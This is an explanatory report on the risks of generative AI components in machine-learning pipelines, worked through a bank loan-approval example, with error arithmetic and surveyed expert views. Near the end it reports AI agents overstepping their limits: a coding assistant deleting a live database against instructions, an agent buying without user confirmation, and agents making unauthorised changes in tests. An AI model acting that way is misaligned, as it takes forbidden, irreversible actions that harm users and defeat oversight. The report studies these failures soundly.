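# Risks of generative AI components inside machine learning pipelines

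## What generative components do in a machine learning pipeline

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Banks use it to estimate whether loan applicants will repay, hospitals to flag suspicious scans, and employers to sort job applications. Most of these systems take in a fixed set of facts about a case and return a number or a category. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, developers have increasingly used generative models, which produce new content such as text, code or images, to help build and run such systems. The most familiar generative model is the large language model (LLM), which learns from a vast body of text how to continue the text it receives.

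A machine learning *pipeline* is the series of steps from collecting data, through training and testing a model, to using it on real cases. A *generative component* is a generative model, usually an LLM, that does one or more of those steps. This report covers the risks of generative components, not those of chatbots that people consult directly. The difference matters to the person affected. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice about a loan knows where the advice came from, but an applicant whom a bank turns down may never learn that an LLM labelled the data behind the refusal or wrote part of the code. The loan officer may not know either.

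### The steps of a loan-approval system

A bank's loan-approval system is a realistic example. The European Banking Authority's *Special topic* on artificial intelligence describes growing use of AI in credit scoring and in assessing whether customers can afford their debts.

The pipeline starts when the bank collects applications. Each includes a form, payslips, bank statements and a credit file, and the bank reduces these to a row in a table, with columns such as monthly income, monthly debt payments and missed payments.

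The next step is labelling. A *label* is the answer attached to an example, here "repaid" or "defaulted" for each past loan. Lenders have an advantage over most users of machine learning, because the outcome is on record after a few years. Answers that people can trust, because they come from a recorded outcome or careful human work, are called *ground truth*. But the bank has outcomes only for the loans it granted, and nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Some of the granted loans are also hard to label. If a borrower renegotiated the terms and then repaid everything two years late, somebody has to read the case notes and choose a label.

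In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Logistic regression, one of the simplest models in wide use, multiplies each column by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant to get a total *z*, and converts the total into a probability of default:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose training yields a constant of −3, a weight of 2 on the share of income that goes to debt payments, and a weight of 0.5 on each missed payment. An applicant who earns £3,000 a month, pays £1,200 of it towards debts and has never missed a payment gets z = −3 + 2 × 0.4 = −2.2, which corresponds to a default probability of about 10%. With two missed payments, the probability would be 23%.

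The bank tests the model on past loans held back from training, comparing its predictions with what happened. A careful bank also compares error rates between groups of applicants. The test is reliable only if its labels are accurate. If the same mistake appears throughout the training and test labels, the model will learn the mistake and score well for repeating it.

Then the system starts deciding on real applications, a period that engineers call *run time*. The bank picks a cut-off, say 15%, and refuses anyone whose score is higher. Staff monitor the system for as long as it is in use. They compare predicted defaults with real ones, but a loan can take a year or more to go bad. In the meantime, they can watch for sudden shifts in the approval rate or the mix of applicants.

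### Classifiers and generative models

The logistic regression above is a *classifier*, a model that assigns cases to categories, usually by computing a score. Many lenders use more complex classifiers. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) uses the term "classical machine learning" for a family of models that ranges from logistic regression to neural networks with many layers, and credit underwriting is among the family's standard uses. The complex models are much harder to interpret, but in a loan system they too take a fixed set of columns and output a number between 0 and 1. An analyst who wants to know how income affects the score can change the income, leave everything else alone, and run the model again.

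An LLM generates text one fragment at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given all the text so far, and then picks one. Given a payslip and asked for the applicant's monthly income, it may return "3,000", "£3,000 before tax", a paragraph of caveats, or a figure that appears nowhere in the document. Made-up content that a model presents as fact is called a *hallucination*.

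Using an LLM to extract incomes from payslips creates two problems for a bank. First, the output is open-ended, so nobody can list in advance all the ways it might be wrong. Second, the output usually depends on the document, but nothing in the mechanism guarantees this. The LLM has learned a great deal about what payslips usually look like, and it can produce a plausible income from that background as easily as from the page. A classifier can also be badly wrong about an applicant, but it cannot add a made-up income to the applicant's record.

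The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. Several participants thought that, as generative AI spread, their traditional way of validating a model by understanding how its inputs map to its outputs could not continue in its current form. They wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system may do.

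Training a large generative model from scratch is so expensive that only a few specialised firms do it, and 63% of the financial firms that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed run internal workflows on models from outside suppliers. A bank that trained its own classifier decides when to replace it, but the supplier of a hosted model can alter it without the knowledge of a bank that uses it, which is called a *silent model change*.

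### Five roles in the loan system

Lones's tutorial *Pitfalls and risks of generative AI in machine learning* (2026) distinguishes four uses of generative AI in machine learning: as a component of the pipeline, as the pipeline's designer, as a synthesizer of data and as an analyst. Grading the output of other models has become common enough to count as a fifth. In the loan system, the roles are as follows.

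An LLM can take part in the decision at run time, for example by extracting figures from payslips, summarising an applicant's letter, or recommending a verdict to a loan officer. Suppose the applicant from the earlier example is paid £1,500 twice a month, and the LLM records £1,500 as the monthly income. Debt payments now appear to take up 80% of income instead of 40%. The classifier correctly computes a default probability of 20% from the wrong figure, and the bank refuses a loan it would otherwise have granted.

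When the LLM is a source of data or labels, the bank uses it before any applicant arrives. The bank could have it go through thousands of old case notes and mark each loan "repaid" or "defaulted". Or, if few self-employed people have borrowed from the bank before, it could have the LLM invent examples of such borrowers. Examples that a model produces, rather than ones collected from the world, are *synthetic data*. If the LLM marks every borrower whose notes mention an agreed payment break as "defaulted", the classifier learns to treat payment breaks as a warning sign and counts them against later applicants who have one on their credit file.

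An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades the outputs of another model. The bank's staff can check only a small sample of the figures that the first component extracts from payslips, so a second LLM scores the rest. If the judge gives high marks to tidy but wrong extractions, the bank can put a faulty component into service and assess applicants using double-counted debts and halved incomes.

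LLMs also write the scripts that connect the pipeline's steps, such as those that merge tables, fill in missing values, compute ratios and start the training run. This code can be wrong and still run without raising an error. For example, if self-employed applicants leave "years with current employer" blank and a script replaces the blanks with zeros, those applicants will look as if they have just started a new job.

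Finally, the bank can use an LLM as an analyst to write up test results for the risk committee or to explain to customers why the bank turned them down. If the LLM writes that two groups of applicants face equal error rates when the table underneath shows a gap, the committee will approve a model that wrongly refuses one group more often than the other.

The generative model necessarily processes the applicant's own file only in the run-time role. A faulty label or line of code harms applicants later, through the classifier, when the bank may no longer be running the LLM that produced it. A bank could therefore keep LLMs out of its lending decisions in good faith and still refuse people because of an LLM's mistake.

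### How common these uses are

*Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 29 people from 14 organisations in the United States, conducted between May and August 2024. Nineteen were practitioners developing generative AI models or products, and 10 were experts in responsible AI. Practitioners described using one generative model to build or test another at nearly every stage. They generated training data, especially where real records were scarce or confidential. One used a larger model as an "oracle" for *distillation*, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a bigger one (the teacher). Practitioners also generated test cases and simulated users, had LLM judges score the results, and sometimes had an LLM write the judge's scoring rubric. Many did not at first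 think of the judge's scores as data.

The main reasons were money and time. One practitioner who worked on tests that try to provoke a model into harmful output said that a hired security expert could spend up to 45 minutes on a single sample. In another organisation, dozens of teams ran far more evaluations every week than human graders could score.

Checks on generated output had not kept up with its use. Participants most often looked through some of the output by eye, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". A few ran small studies with doctors or other specialists, or measured how a batch of synthetic data affected the model they trained on it. One team had no method yet for evaluating the synthetic data itself, and another relied on the generating model's own confidence scores, which it recognised was circular. Several participants said deadlines made validation a lower priority.

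Spot-checks catch some errors. One practitioner wanted test prompts that reflected a range of social and cultural identities, but found that all the responses were about tacos because a single example mentioning Mexican food had ended up in the prompts and overridden the rest. That error is easy to see, but a batch of invented self-employed borrowers whose incomes are all 10% too low would look ordinary to someone scrolling through it.

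Kapania and colleagues also found that many practitioners used the same model, or similar ones, at several points, for example to produce both the training data and the test data. In the loan system, one LLM would label the old loans used for both training and testing, so its mistakes would count as correct answers in the test. The interviews show that people rely on machine-made labels and grades, often with little checking.

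This evidence cannot establish how many people do this. The nineteen practitioners are not a representative sample of the industry, because the researchers found them through social media, personal contacts and referrals. They were also building generative products, not loan classifiers. The evidence dates from mid-2024, which is a long time ago in this field.

The best recent, large-scale evidence comes from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), two of Britain's financial regulators, received answers from 196 firms for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to a law firm's summary, Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 86% of the firms used AI, and generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems they reported. The nearest equivalent figure in the Bank of England's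 *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) is for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, which made up 17% of use cases.

The two percentages are not strictly comparable. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between the surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 results rest on 105 full responses. Those changes alone probably do not explain a rise from 17% to 56%, but they make the exact size of the increase uncertain.

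The same survey gives some idea of how much decision-making firms leave to generative models. It covered AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions and adjusting to the results, and are now usually built around an LLM. Of the full respondents, 80% had deployed agents. Most of these agents make recommendations and leave the decision to a human, and only 2% of respondents had given any agent broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to do things like approving customer outcomes. An LLM that grants or refuses loans by itself would therefore be unusual, but one that prepares a recommendation for a loan officer would not, and it is still a run-time component.

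International figures are consistent with this. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026 and found that 75% were at least piloting classical machine learning and 71% generative AI, so at least 46% were doing both. Three quarters were at least piloting AI in software development, and 42% had fully deployed it, so writing code is probably the most widespread role. In credit risk and underwriting, 54% were at least piloting AI of any kind. The firms volunteered and assessed themselves, so enthusiasts are likely to be over-represented.

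The evidence on generative AI in lending specifically is more limited. McKinsey's *Banking on gen AI in the credit business*, which reports on the consultancy's own survey, found that executives saw drafting credit memos and early warning of borrowers in trouble as particularly promising uses, though most banks said progress had been slower than they expected. None of these totals is broken down by the five roles. If a firm uses an LLM in its software department and a classifier in its lending department, the figures are the same whether the two are unconnected or the LLM wrote all of the classifier's training code.

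## The case for keeping them out of high-stakes systems

The most cautious view is that current generative components do not belong in systems whose mistakes can cause people to lose their health, freedom or livelihood. Michael Lones, a computer scientist at Heriot-Watt University, makes an unusually broad argument for caution that covers building the pipeline as well as the final decision. Lones's tutorial *Pitfalls and risks of generative AI in machine learning* (*Patterns*, April 2026) uses loan approval and medical triage (sorting patients by urgency) as its two main examples.

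### Lones on transparency and control

Lones does not think that current LLMs are reliable, trustworthy and unbiased, and their potential benefits depend on those qualities. The blog post *GenAI in machine learning*, which introduces the tutorial, gives the example of a health insurer. An LLM might improve the insurer's decisions by reading documents that do not fit into a table and by adding general medical knowledge to cases that the insurer's own records cover poorly.

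Hallucination contributes to the loss of control, since an LLM can base a recommendation on data it has made up. Agents add to the problem because they may bring irrelevant or false information from databases or the web into the decision, or invent a result when they should have searched for it. Lones also lists unannounced model changes and a larger attack surface as drawbacks.

The loss of transparency matters most when someone asks why a bank refused a loan. The bank can answer from the weights of a logistic regression, but it is very hard to work out how an LLM reached its decision, and even harder when the LLM acts as an agent or exchanges messages with other LLMs. This makes it difficult for a bank that uses LLMs to meet legal duties to explain its decisions.

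Lones thinks these risks compound when developers use generative models for several tasks. In Heriot-Watt University's *Study warns cost-cutting use of generative AI could increase cyber-attack risks*, Lones warns that such uses "can interact in unpredictable and hard to understand ways". In the loan system, one LLM might mislabel payment breaks as defaults. Another, writing up the test results, might correctly report that the classifier is good at spotting risky borrowers as defined by those faulty labels. The risk committee would then have less reason to check the labels.

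Lones acknowledges that the argument has limits. People already use LLMs to filter spam, recommend products and route customer support tickets, and a bad product recommendation wastes about two seconds of someone's time. For sectors where decisions affect lives and livelihoods, Lones advises against adding too much complexity but doesn't call for a ban. The objection applies to current models, and Lones expects to drop it if generative AI reaches human-level intelligence.

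### Hidden technical debt

The idea that the parts of a learning system can interact badly is older than LLMs. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes the maintenance problems that Google engineers met in running such systems. Technical debt means software shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper argues that much of this debt in machine learning is hidden because it lies in the connections between parts, where a code review may not reveal it.

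Training fits a model to its inputs as they are, faults included, so a change to one input can disrupt how the model uses all the others. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" sums up this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

Fixing a fault in an LLM component can also make the whole system worse. Suppose the LLM that reads payslips has always recorded incomes 10% too low, both in the training data and at run time. For a borrower who earns £2,000 a month and pays £1,200 towards debts, it records an income of £1,800. Debt payments appear to take up 67% of income, and the bank's formula gives a default probability of 15.9%. That figure is about right for such borrowers, because training fitted the formula's weights to the low incomes, and the bank refuses them under its 15% cut-off. If the supplier then fixes the fault, the LLM records £2,000, the formula gives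 14.2%, and the bank starts granting loans to people whose real risk is still 15.9%.

Repairs can add to technical debt. If a component makes a regular mistake, the quickest fix is to train a second model to correct its output. Sculley and colleagues called a chain of such fixes a correction cascade, and warned that it can reach a point where improving any one part makes the whole system less accurate. LLMs probably make this more tempting, because adding a correction step may take only a new prompt.

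The paper is based on engineering experience and doesn't measure how often these failures occur. It also doesn't argue for keeping machine learning out of any system. It treats some technical debt as worth taking on and suggests remedies, such as freezing a version of an input until engineers have vetted its replacement. Still, it concludes that a tiny gain in accuracy rarely justifies a massive increase in complexity, which is close to Lones's advice.

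### How errors compound

Simple arithmetic gives the compounding argument much of its force. Suppose five LLM steps handle each loan application: they read the payslips, sort the bank transactions, summarise the applicant's letter, extract the credit file and draft a recommendation. Each step is right 98% of the time. If the steps fail independently, so that an error at one makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all five are right is

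0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.904

About 9.6% of applications therefore contain at least one error. That is roughly 960 out of 10,000 applications, compared with 200 for a single step.

The combined failure rate can range from 2%, if all five steps fail on the same applications (perhaps because the scans are blurred), to 10%, if no two steps fail on the same application. The 9.6% calculated by assuming independence is therefore close to the worst case. The rate in real systems is probably lower, because a confusing application is likely to cause several steps to fail, especially if the same LLM performs more than one of them.

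Components that fail together produce the lower figure, but they cannot catch each other's mistakes. A loan officer who spots 90% of the faulty applications would reduce the error rate from 9.6% to about 1%. But if all five steps fail on blurred scans and the only check is another LLM that also fails on them, the error rate stays at 2%.

An undetected early error can make later accuracy irrelevant. The 98% accuracy of each later step applies only when its input is correct. If the first step records half of an applicant's actual income, the other four can work perfectly and the bank will still refuse the loan for a false reason.

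Many errors, however, don't change the decision. The applicant who earns £3,000 a month and has never missed a payment stays under the 15% cut-off unless the recorded income falls below about £1,900, so misreading it as £2,900 is harmless. The 9.6% is the share of applications with at least one error, and the share with a wrong decision could be much smaller.

The argument depends on the steps mostly failing on different cases, checks missing the errors, and enough of the errors affecting the outcome. It also treats each application as having an independent chance of error, which suits run-time components but not those that help build the system. A script that replaces blanks with zeros creates an error for every applicant who left the box blank. If 15% of applicants leave it blank, 15% of records contain the error from the first day.

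Error rates can be higher for agents, because a single task can take many steps. If each of 20 independent steps is right 98% of the time, about a third of tasks will contain an error. Keeping that share to 2% would require each step to be right 99.9% of the time. An agent that checks its work and repeats failed steps can do better than this.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A bank that replaced its LLMs with five clerks, each right 98% of the time, would face the same 9.6% chance of at least one error. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies similar reasoning to typing errors in COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

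### Rudin's case for interpretable models

To avoid such complexity, Rudin recommends using models that people can understand. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions rarely need a black box, meaning a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS did.

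Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, arguing that the difference is often negligible when the data form a table with meaningful columns. Lending is one of her main examples. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her April 2026 talk, describes a competition on credit data from the scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to predict defaults with a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team matched the accuracy of the black boxes with scoring systems that fit on a single slide.

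Her explanation is that outcomes such as default are noisy. Two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes because one loses a job, and no model can predict this from the records. When perfect prediction is impossible, many different models come about equally close to the best achievable accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple.

Rudin also rejects keeping a black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matches the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and nobody knows which. She points out in Gulan's *Opening the Black Box* that with an interpretable model, someone refused a loan may notice that the bank used incorrect data, and the bank can correct it.

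Her 2018 paper suggests a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder alternative would require organisations to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. In the loan system, either rule would count heavily against an LLM that recommends verdicts, because a simple classifier can already score the applicants.

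The rules give less guidance on an LLM that reads payslips. The alternatives are clerks and older document software, since a short list of if-then rules cannot read a letter. Rudin told AIhub that nobody knows how to make LLMs interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. Under the stricter rule, the bank could keep the LLM if no interpretable method read payslips equally well.

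A pipeline with an interpretable classifier can still use LLMs in earlier steps, although the classifier makes some of their mistakes easier to find. For example, an analyst who sees a heavy penalty for payment breaks can trace it to the labels. But if an LLM halved incomes only at run time, the classifier's weights would not show the error.

### Where others draw the line

The strictest proposals concern physical danger. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (Cummings, 2025) calls generative AI "inherently unreliable" and unsuitable wherever its use could lead to deaths. It proposes banning generative AI from controlling weapons until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) also considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons, but it recommends strict governance and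 testing over outright bans for AI-enabled weapons in general.

The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, argues that complex machine learning models of every kind come with no performance guarantees, so nobody can trust them to run unsupervised where a failure would cause harm. By that standard, replacing an LLM with another large neural network would not solve the problem.

Governments have mostly issued warnings. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* tells federal institutions that generative AI "may not be suited" to administrative decisions, because its design can limit transparency, accountability and fairness. It classes even summarising a client's information as a higher-risk use, because a summary can change how an officer sees the case. The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* advises public bodies not to use AI of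 any kind "on its own" where it could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, but this does not rule out using an LLM to assist an official.

US bank regulators have not settled whether to keep generative AI out of high-stakes systems. Their April 2026 guidance on managing model risk excludes it as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, tells banks that risk grows with complexity and that they should consider how their models depend on one another. At an American bank, it would apply to the loan classifier but not to the LLM that supplies its figures. The regulators have not banned such LLMs, and they expect each bank to choose suitable controls.

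### Which claims evidence can settle

The cautious view is partly a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. An LLM could be right 99.99% of the time and still fail Cummings's test if nobody could predict when it would be wrong. A low error rate would also not satisfy someone who wants guarantees. Whether a bank should have to meet such standards before using an LLM is a question of values.

Lones's argument depends much more on facts. It is stronger if generative components make more mistakes, or worse ones, than the clerks and software they replace, and if people and automated checks miss many of those mistakes. It also depends on evidence that combining components creates failures that testing each one alone does not reveal. Rudin's argument depends mainly on whether a simpler method can do the particular job equally well.

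Calling LLMs "unreliable" in general is too crude. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested LLMs in emergency triage and found that capable models all ranked patients well by urgency but were weaker at deciding what to do with the ranking. That decision depends on how one weighs sending a sick patient away against treating a healthy one. The equivalent in lending would be an LLM that ranks applicants sensibly by risk but refuses too many or too few of them. The paper recommends telling the model how to weigh the different errors and testing whether it follows the instruction. However, the results concern a single judgement and don't show how errors spread when several generative components work together.

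## The case that these are ordinary engineering risks

Critics of the cautious view think that generative components fail much as other software, suppliers and employees do, and that organisations already know how to deal with such failures. A few come close to denying the hazard altogether, arguing that an LLM should make the system safer if it makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by contrast, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI can do serious harm but deny that the harm is of a new kind or needs drastic remedies. In a later guide in their newsletter of the same name, they say that their point is not "nothing to see here, move along" and reject the label of AI sceptic.

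### What the component replaces

Without an LLM, data is often labeled by a tired or badly paid person, and sometimes not labeled at all. In an early comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same written instructions to ChatGPT and to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. Both classified tweets and news articles, for example by topic or by the writer's stance on a law. Across 6,183 texts, ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

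"Accuracy" here meant agreement with trained research assistants, measured only on texts that two assistants had labeled the same way. The comparison therefore left out the most ambiguous texts and could not have shown ChatGPT to be better than the assistants. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, and its accuracy was sometimes poor. On one set of tweets, it correctly judged whether a tweet was about content moderation only 59% of the time.

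ChatGPT was also very consistent. Two runs gave the same label at least 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two research assistants and 56% for two crowd workers. This consistency can make the remaining errors more harmful. Suppose a bank has 10,000 old loans to label. Clerks mislabel 8% of them, more or less at random. An LLM mislabels only 6%, but these are all borrowers who took an agreed payment break and then repaid in full. The LLM's labels are probably still worse for training, because a classifier can learn a false rule about payment breaks from them. Statistical methods can correct for some of this if the bank also has a sample of careful human labels.

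The result also depends on the task. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (Nadăs, Diosan and Tomescu, 2025) describes an early experiment on judging whether film reviews were positive. A classifier trained on 3,000 human-labelled sentences reached 88% accuracy, and one trained on 6,000 examples generated by GPT-3 reached 76%. The generated examples cost about $29, roughly a tenth of the price of the human labels.

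*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 LLMs and four specialised medical tools on 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Some of the testing took place in 2026. A panel of 29 doctors rated the benefit and harm of thousands of possible actions. Following a system's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. In most of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed.

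Doing nothing is a weak comparison, since most of these patients would otherwise have relied on their doctor's judgement. The researchers therefore ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors each wrote plans for six cases, some with conventional resources and some with help from GPT-5.4. The doctors did better with the LLM but still scored lower than leading LLMs working alone, partly because they left out good suggestions. This is strong evidence for the comparison argument, and it casts doubt on the assumption that giving a person the final say always makes a system safer.

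The study is a limited guide to other settings. It compared doctors with models on an overall score that gave more weight to severe errors, not on how often each would cause severe harm. Every model also did worse when the researchers changed case details that should not have affected the advice. A bank would have to run its own comparison, giving the same payslips to the LLM, the clerks and the older document software, and counting halved incomes separately from errors of a few pounds.

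Ramakrishnan, a professor at MIT Sloan, says in the school's *Machine learning and generative AI* that LLMs can be more accurate than a custom-built model on everyday language, but he recommends traditional machine learning for specialised predictions. Following this advice, the bank would use an LLM to read an applicant's letter and a classifier to score the application, and Rudin would probably agree about the scoring.

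### Deployment, validation and liability

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that AI does harm when people deploy it, not when developers build it. An LLM that misreads payslips hurts nobody until a bank acts on its figures, so the bank has many chances to prevent the harm, using methods engineers have relied on for decades. It can audit the system before launch and monitor it afterwards. It can add fail-safes, which return a system to a safe state when something goes wrong, and circuit breakers, which stop it when a measurement crosses a set limit. It can also limit the LLM's access to the data it needs and make decisions easy to reverse.

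In the loan system, a simple program could compare the income the LLM records with the salary payments on the applicant's bank statements. For the applicant who is paid £1,500 twice a month, the program would find that the LLM's monthly figure of £1,500 conflicts with the £3,000 arriving in the account each month, and a clerk could check the payslip. The LLM would be no more reliable, but the applicant would not lose the loan because of its error.

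For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor criticise rules that treat a whole field, such as insurance or hiring, as high-risk. Risk may vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. This is a good objection to banning generative components from lending altogether. However, their example of a relatively innocuous task is reading text from scanned documents, and a mistake in that task halved the applicant's recorded income. The risk of this task depends on what later steps do with the text.

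van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, in *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space* (2026), offer a way to divide up responsibility. They interviewed data and technology executives at 41 organisations and distinguish *embedded* risks, which come with the model, from *enacted* risks, which come from an organisation's choices about how to use it. An LLM's tendency to invent incomes is an embedded risk. Sending its figures to the classifier unchecked is an enacted one.

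A bank cannot eliminate embedded risks, but it can choose its supplier carefully, test the model independently and insist on a contract that requires notice of changes. The bank is responsible for controlling enacted risks. This distinction makes it harder for a bank to blame its supplier for a missing check. However, the interviews show how executives think about these risks and don't measure how well the remedies work.

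Ordinary validation can also fail badly, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. Its training inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognised. The tool was not a generative model, which supports the claim that such failures are not new. But the case is poor evidence that they are easy to manage, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that auditing methods cannot yet reliably catch this kind of error.

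Liability works best when people can trace a harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. After a crash, it is clear whose car was involved, and the self-driving company Cruise fell behind its rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. The harms of social media are much harder to attribute, and market pressure has done less to prevent them.

A faulty loan refusal is more like the social media case. The applicant sees only the refusal and may not know there is anything to sue over. Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend logging the prompts, outputs and human interventions at every step where generative AI influences a decision. Without these records, even a determined applicant would struggle to prove what went wrong.

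Ordinary risks can still be regulated. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI is already causing.

### Laboratory tests and real failures

Another objection is that alarming laboratory results depend on conditions that no competent team would create. Narayanan and Kapoor raise a version of this objection about persuasion tests. One study measured, among other things, whether a model could persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity anyway, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could persuade someone to do something dangerous. Critics of model collapse research similarly object to experiments that discard all the real data.

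Research on software packages that LLMs invent partly supports the view that these are ordinary engineering risks. Programmers usually install ready-made packages from public registries. LLMs that write code sometimes name packages that don't exist. An attacker could register one of those names, upload malware under it and wait for someone to follow the LLM's instructions and install it.

Attacks that use package names that models invent do happen, but they are much rarer than the hallucinations that make them possible. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) could check how often anyone registers such names, because a list of them had been public by accident for six months. Only about 1% of the invented names became real packages in that time, and publishing a name had no detectable effect on whether anyone registered it. Still, at least 23 of the names that the models suggested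 had previously hosted malware, and someone registered another with malware after the tests.

Failures in deployed products are harder to dismiss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation, and New York City's official chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

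The objection also assumes that most teams are careful, but the spot-checking that Kapania and colleagues found gives reason to doubt this. A critic who wants to discount an experiment should identify the unrealistic condition and show that the result disappears without it.

### Do warnings expire?

Ramakrishnan adds that his advice on specialised tasks may change because generative models are improving rapidly. If error rates are falling fast, a bank that rejected an LLM because of a 2024 test may be relying on an outdated result.

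Invented package names are a good test of this argument, because Churilov gave 2026 models the same prompts that Spracklen and colleagues used on models from 2023 and 2024. Two other papers compare successive models from the same company. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often models made up academic references. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models on factual questions beyond their knowledge and recorded how often they answered wrongly instead of declining.

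| Error | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented packages, as a share of all packages named | 3.6% for the best model; averages of 5.2% (commercial) and 21.7% (open-source) | 3.6% to 5.0% across five models |
| Made-up references, OpenAI | 45.3% (GPT-4o-mini) | 11.4% (GPT-5-mini) |
| Made-up references, Anthropic | 48.8% (Haiku 3.5) | 56.8% (Haiku 4.5) |
| Wrong answers instead of declining, OpenAI | 98–99% (GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini) | 3–4% (GPT-5 nano and mini) |

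Weaker models have caught up on package names, but the best result has hardly changed in two years. The real improvement may be even smaller than it appears, because the 2024 figures have not been corrected for false alarms. Churilov checked names against the live registries and removed several kinds of false alarm, which lowered the 2026 rates by about a fifth.

However, the newer group included small, cheap models. The two from Anthropic ran without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's ran at its minimal reasoning setting. Stronger models have come out since, but the results may still be relevant to a bank that wants to process thousands of payslips cheaply.

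The other rows show that some warnings do become outdated. OpenAI's newer small models are far more willing to decline questions they cannot answer. But a customer who replaced Haiku 3.5 with Haiku 4.5 to get fewer made-up references would have got more of them. If an error rate comes from an older model, that is a reason to test the new one rather than assume the problem has gone away.

Software can also make a persistent error less dangerous by catching it. For example, a script can quickly check whether a package exists, although this doesn't help if an attacker has already registered the name.

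Rabanser and colleagues looked for a broader trend. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated customer service, repeating each task five times. Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but reliability improved only a little. Their measure of consistency takes the share *p* of runs in which an agent completes a task and calculates

consistency = (2p − 1)²

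before averaging over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If such an agent handled loan applications, the same applicant could get a different answer on a different day.

The newest models made unauthorised changes and broke other rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The exact rates are uncertain because the two task sets were small (165 and 26 tasks) and an LLM judge identified the violations.

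### When errors are rare but severe

A system that makes fewer errors can still do more harm. Suppose clerks make a mistake on 2% of loan applications, and each mistake costs the applicant £200 on average. The expected cost is £4 per application. Suppose an LLM makes such mistakes on only 0.5% of applications, which lowers that cost to £1. But on one application in 5,000, it also invents a record of fraud that other lenders also see, which costs the applicant £50,000. This adds £10 per application, so the LLM's expected cost is £11, nearly three times the clerks', even though it makes about a quarter as many mistakes.

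The comparison with clerks is still the right one, but it has to account for how severe the errors are. One executive told van der Meulen and colleagues that hallucinations might be improbable but would have very serious consequences for the company.

Validation also becomes much harder. If one application in 5,000 gets an invented fraud record, and these errors occur independently, a test on 1,000 applications has an 82% chance of finding none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 5,000, the bank would need about 15,000 test applications with no invented records. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that in medicine, expert review of a sample of cases cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures.

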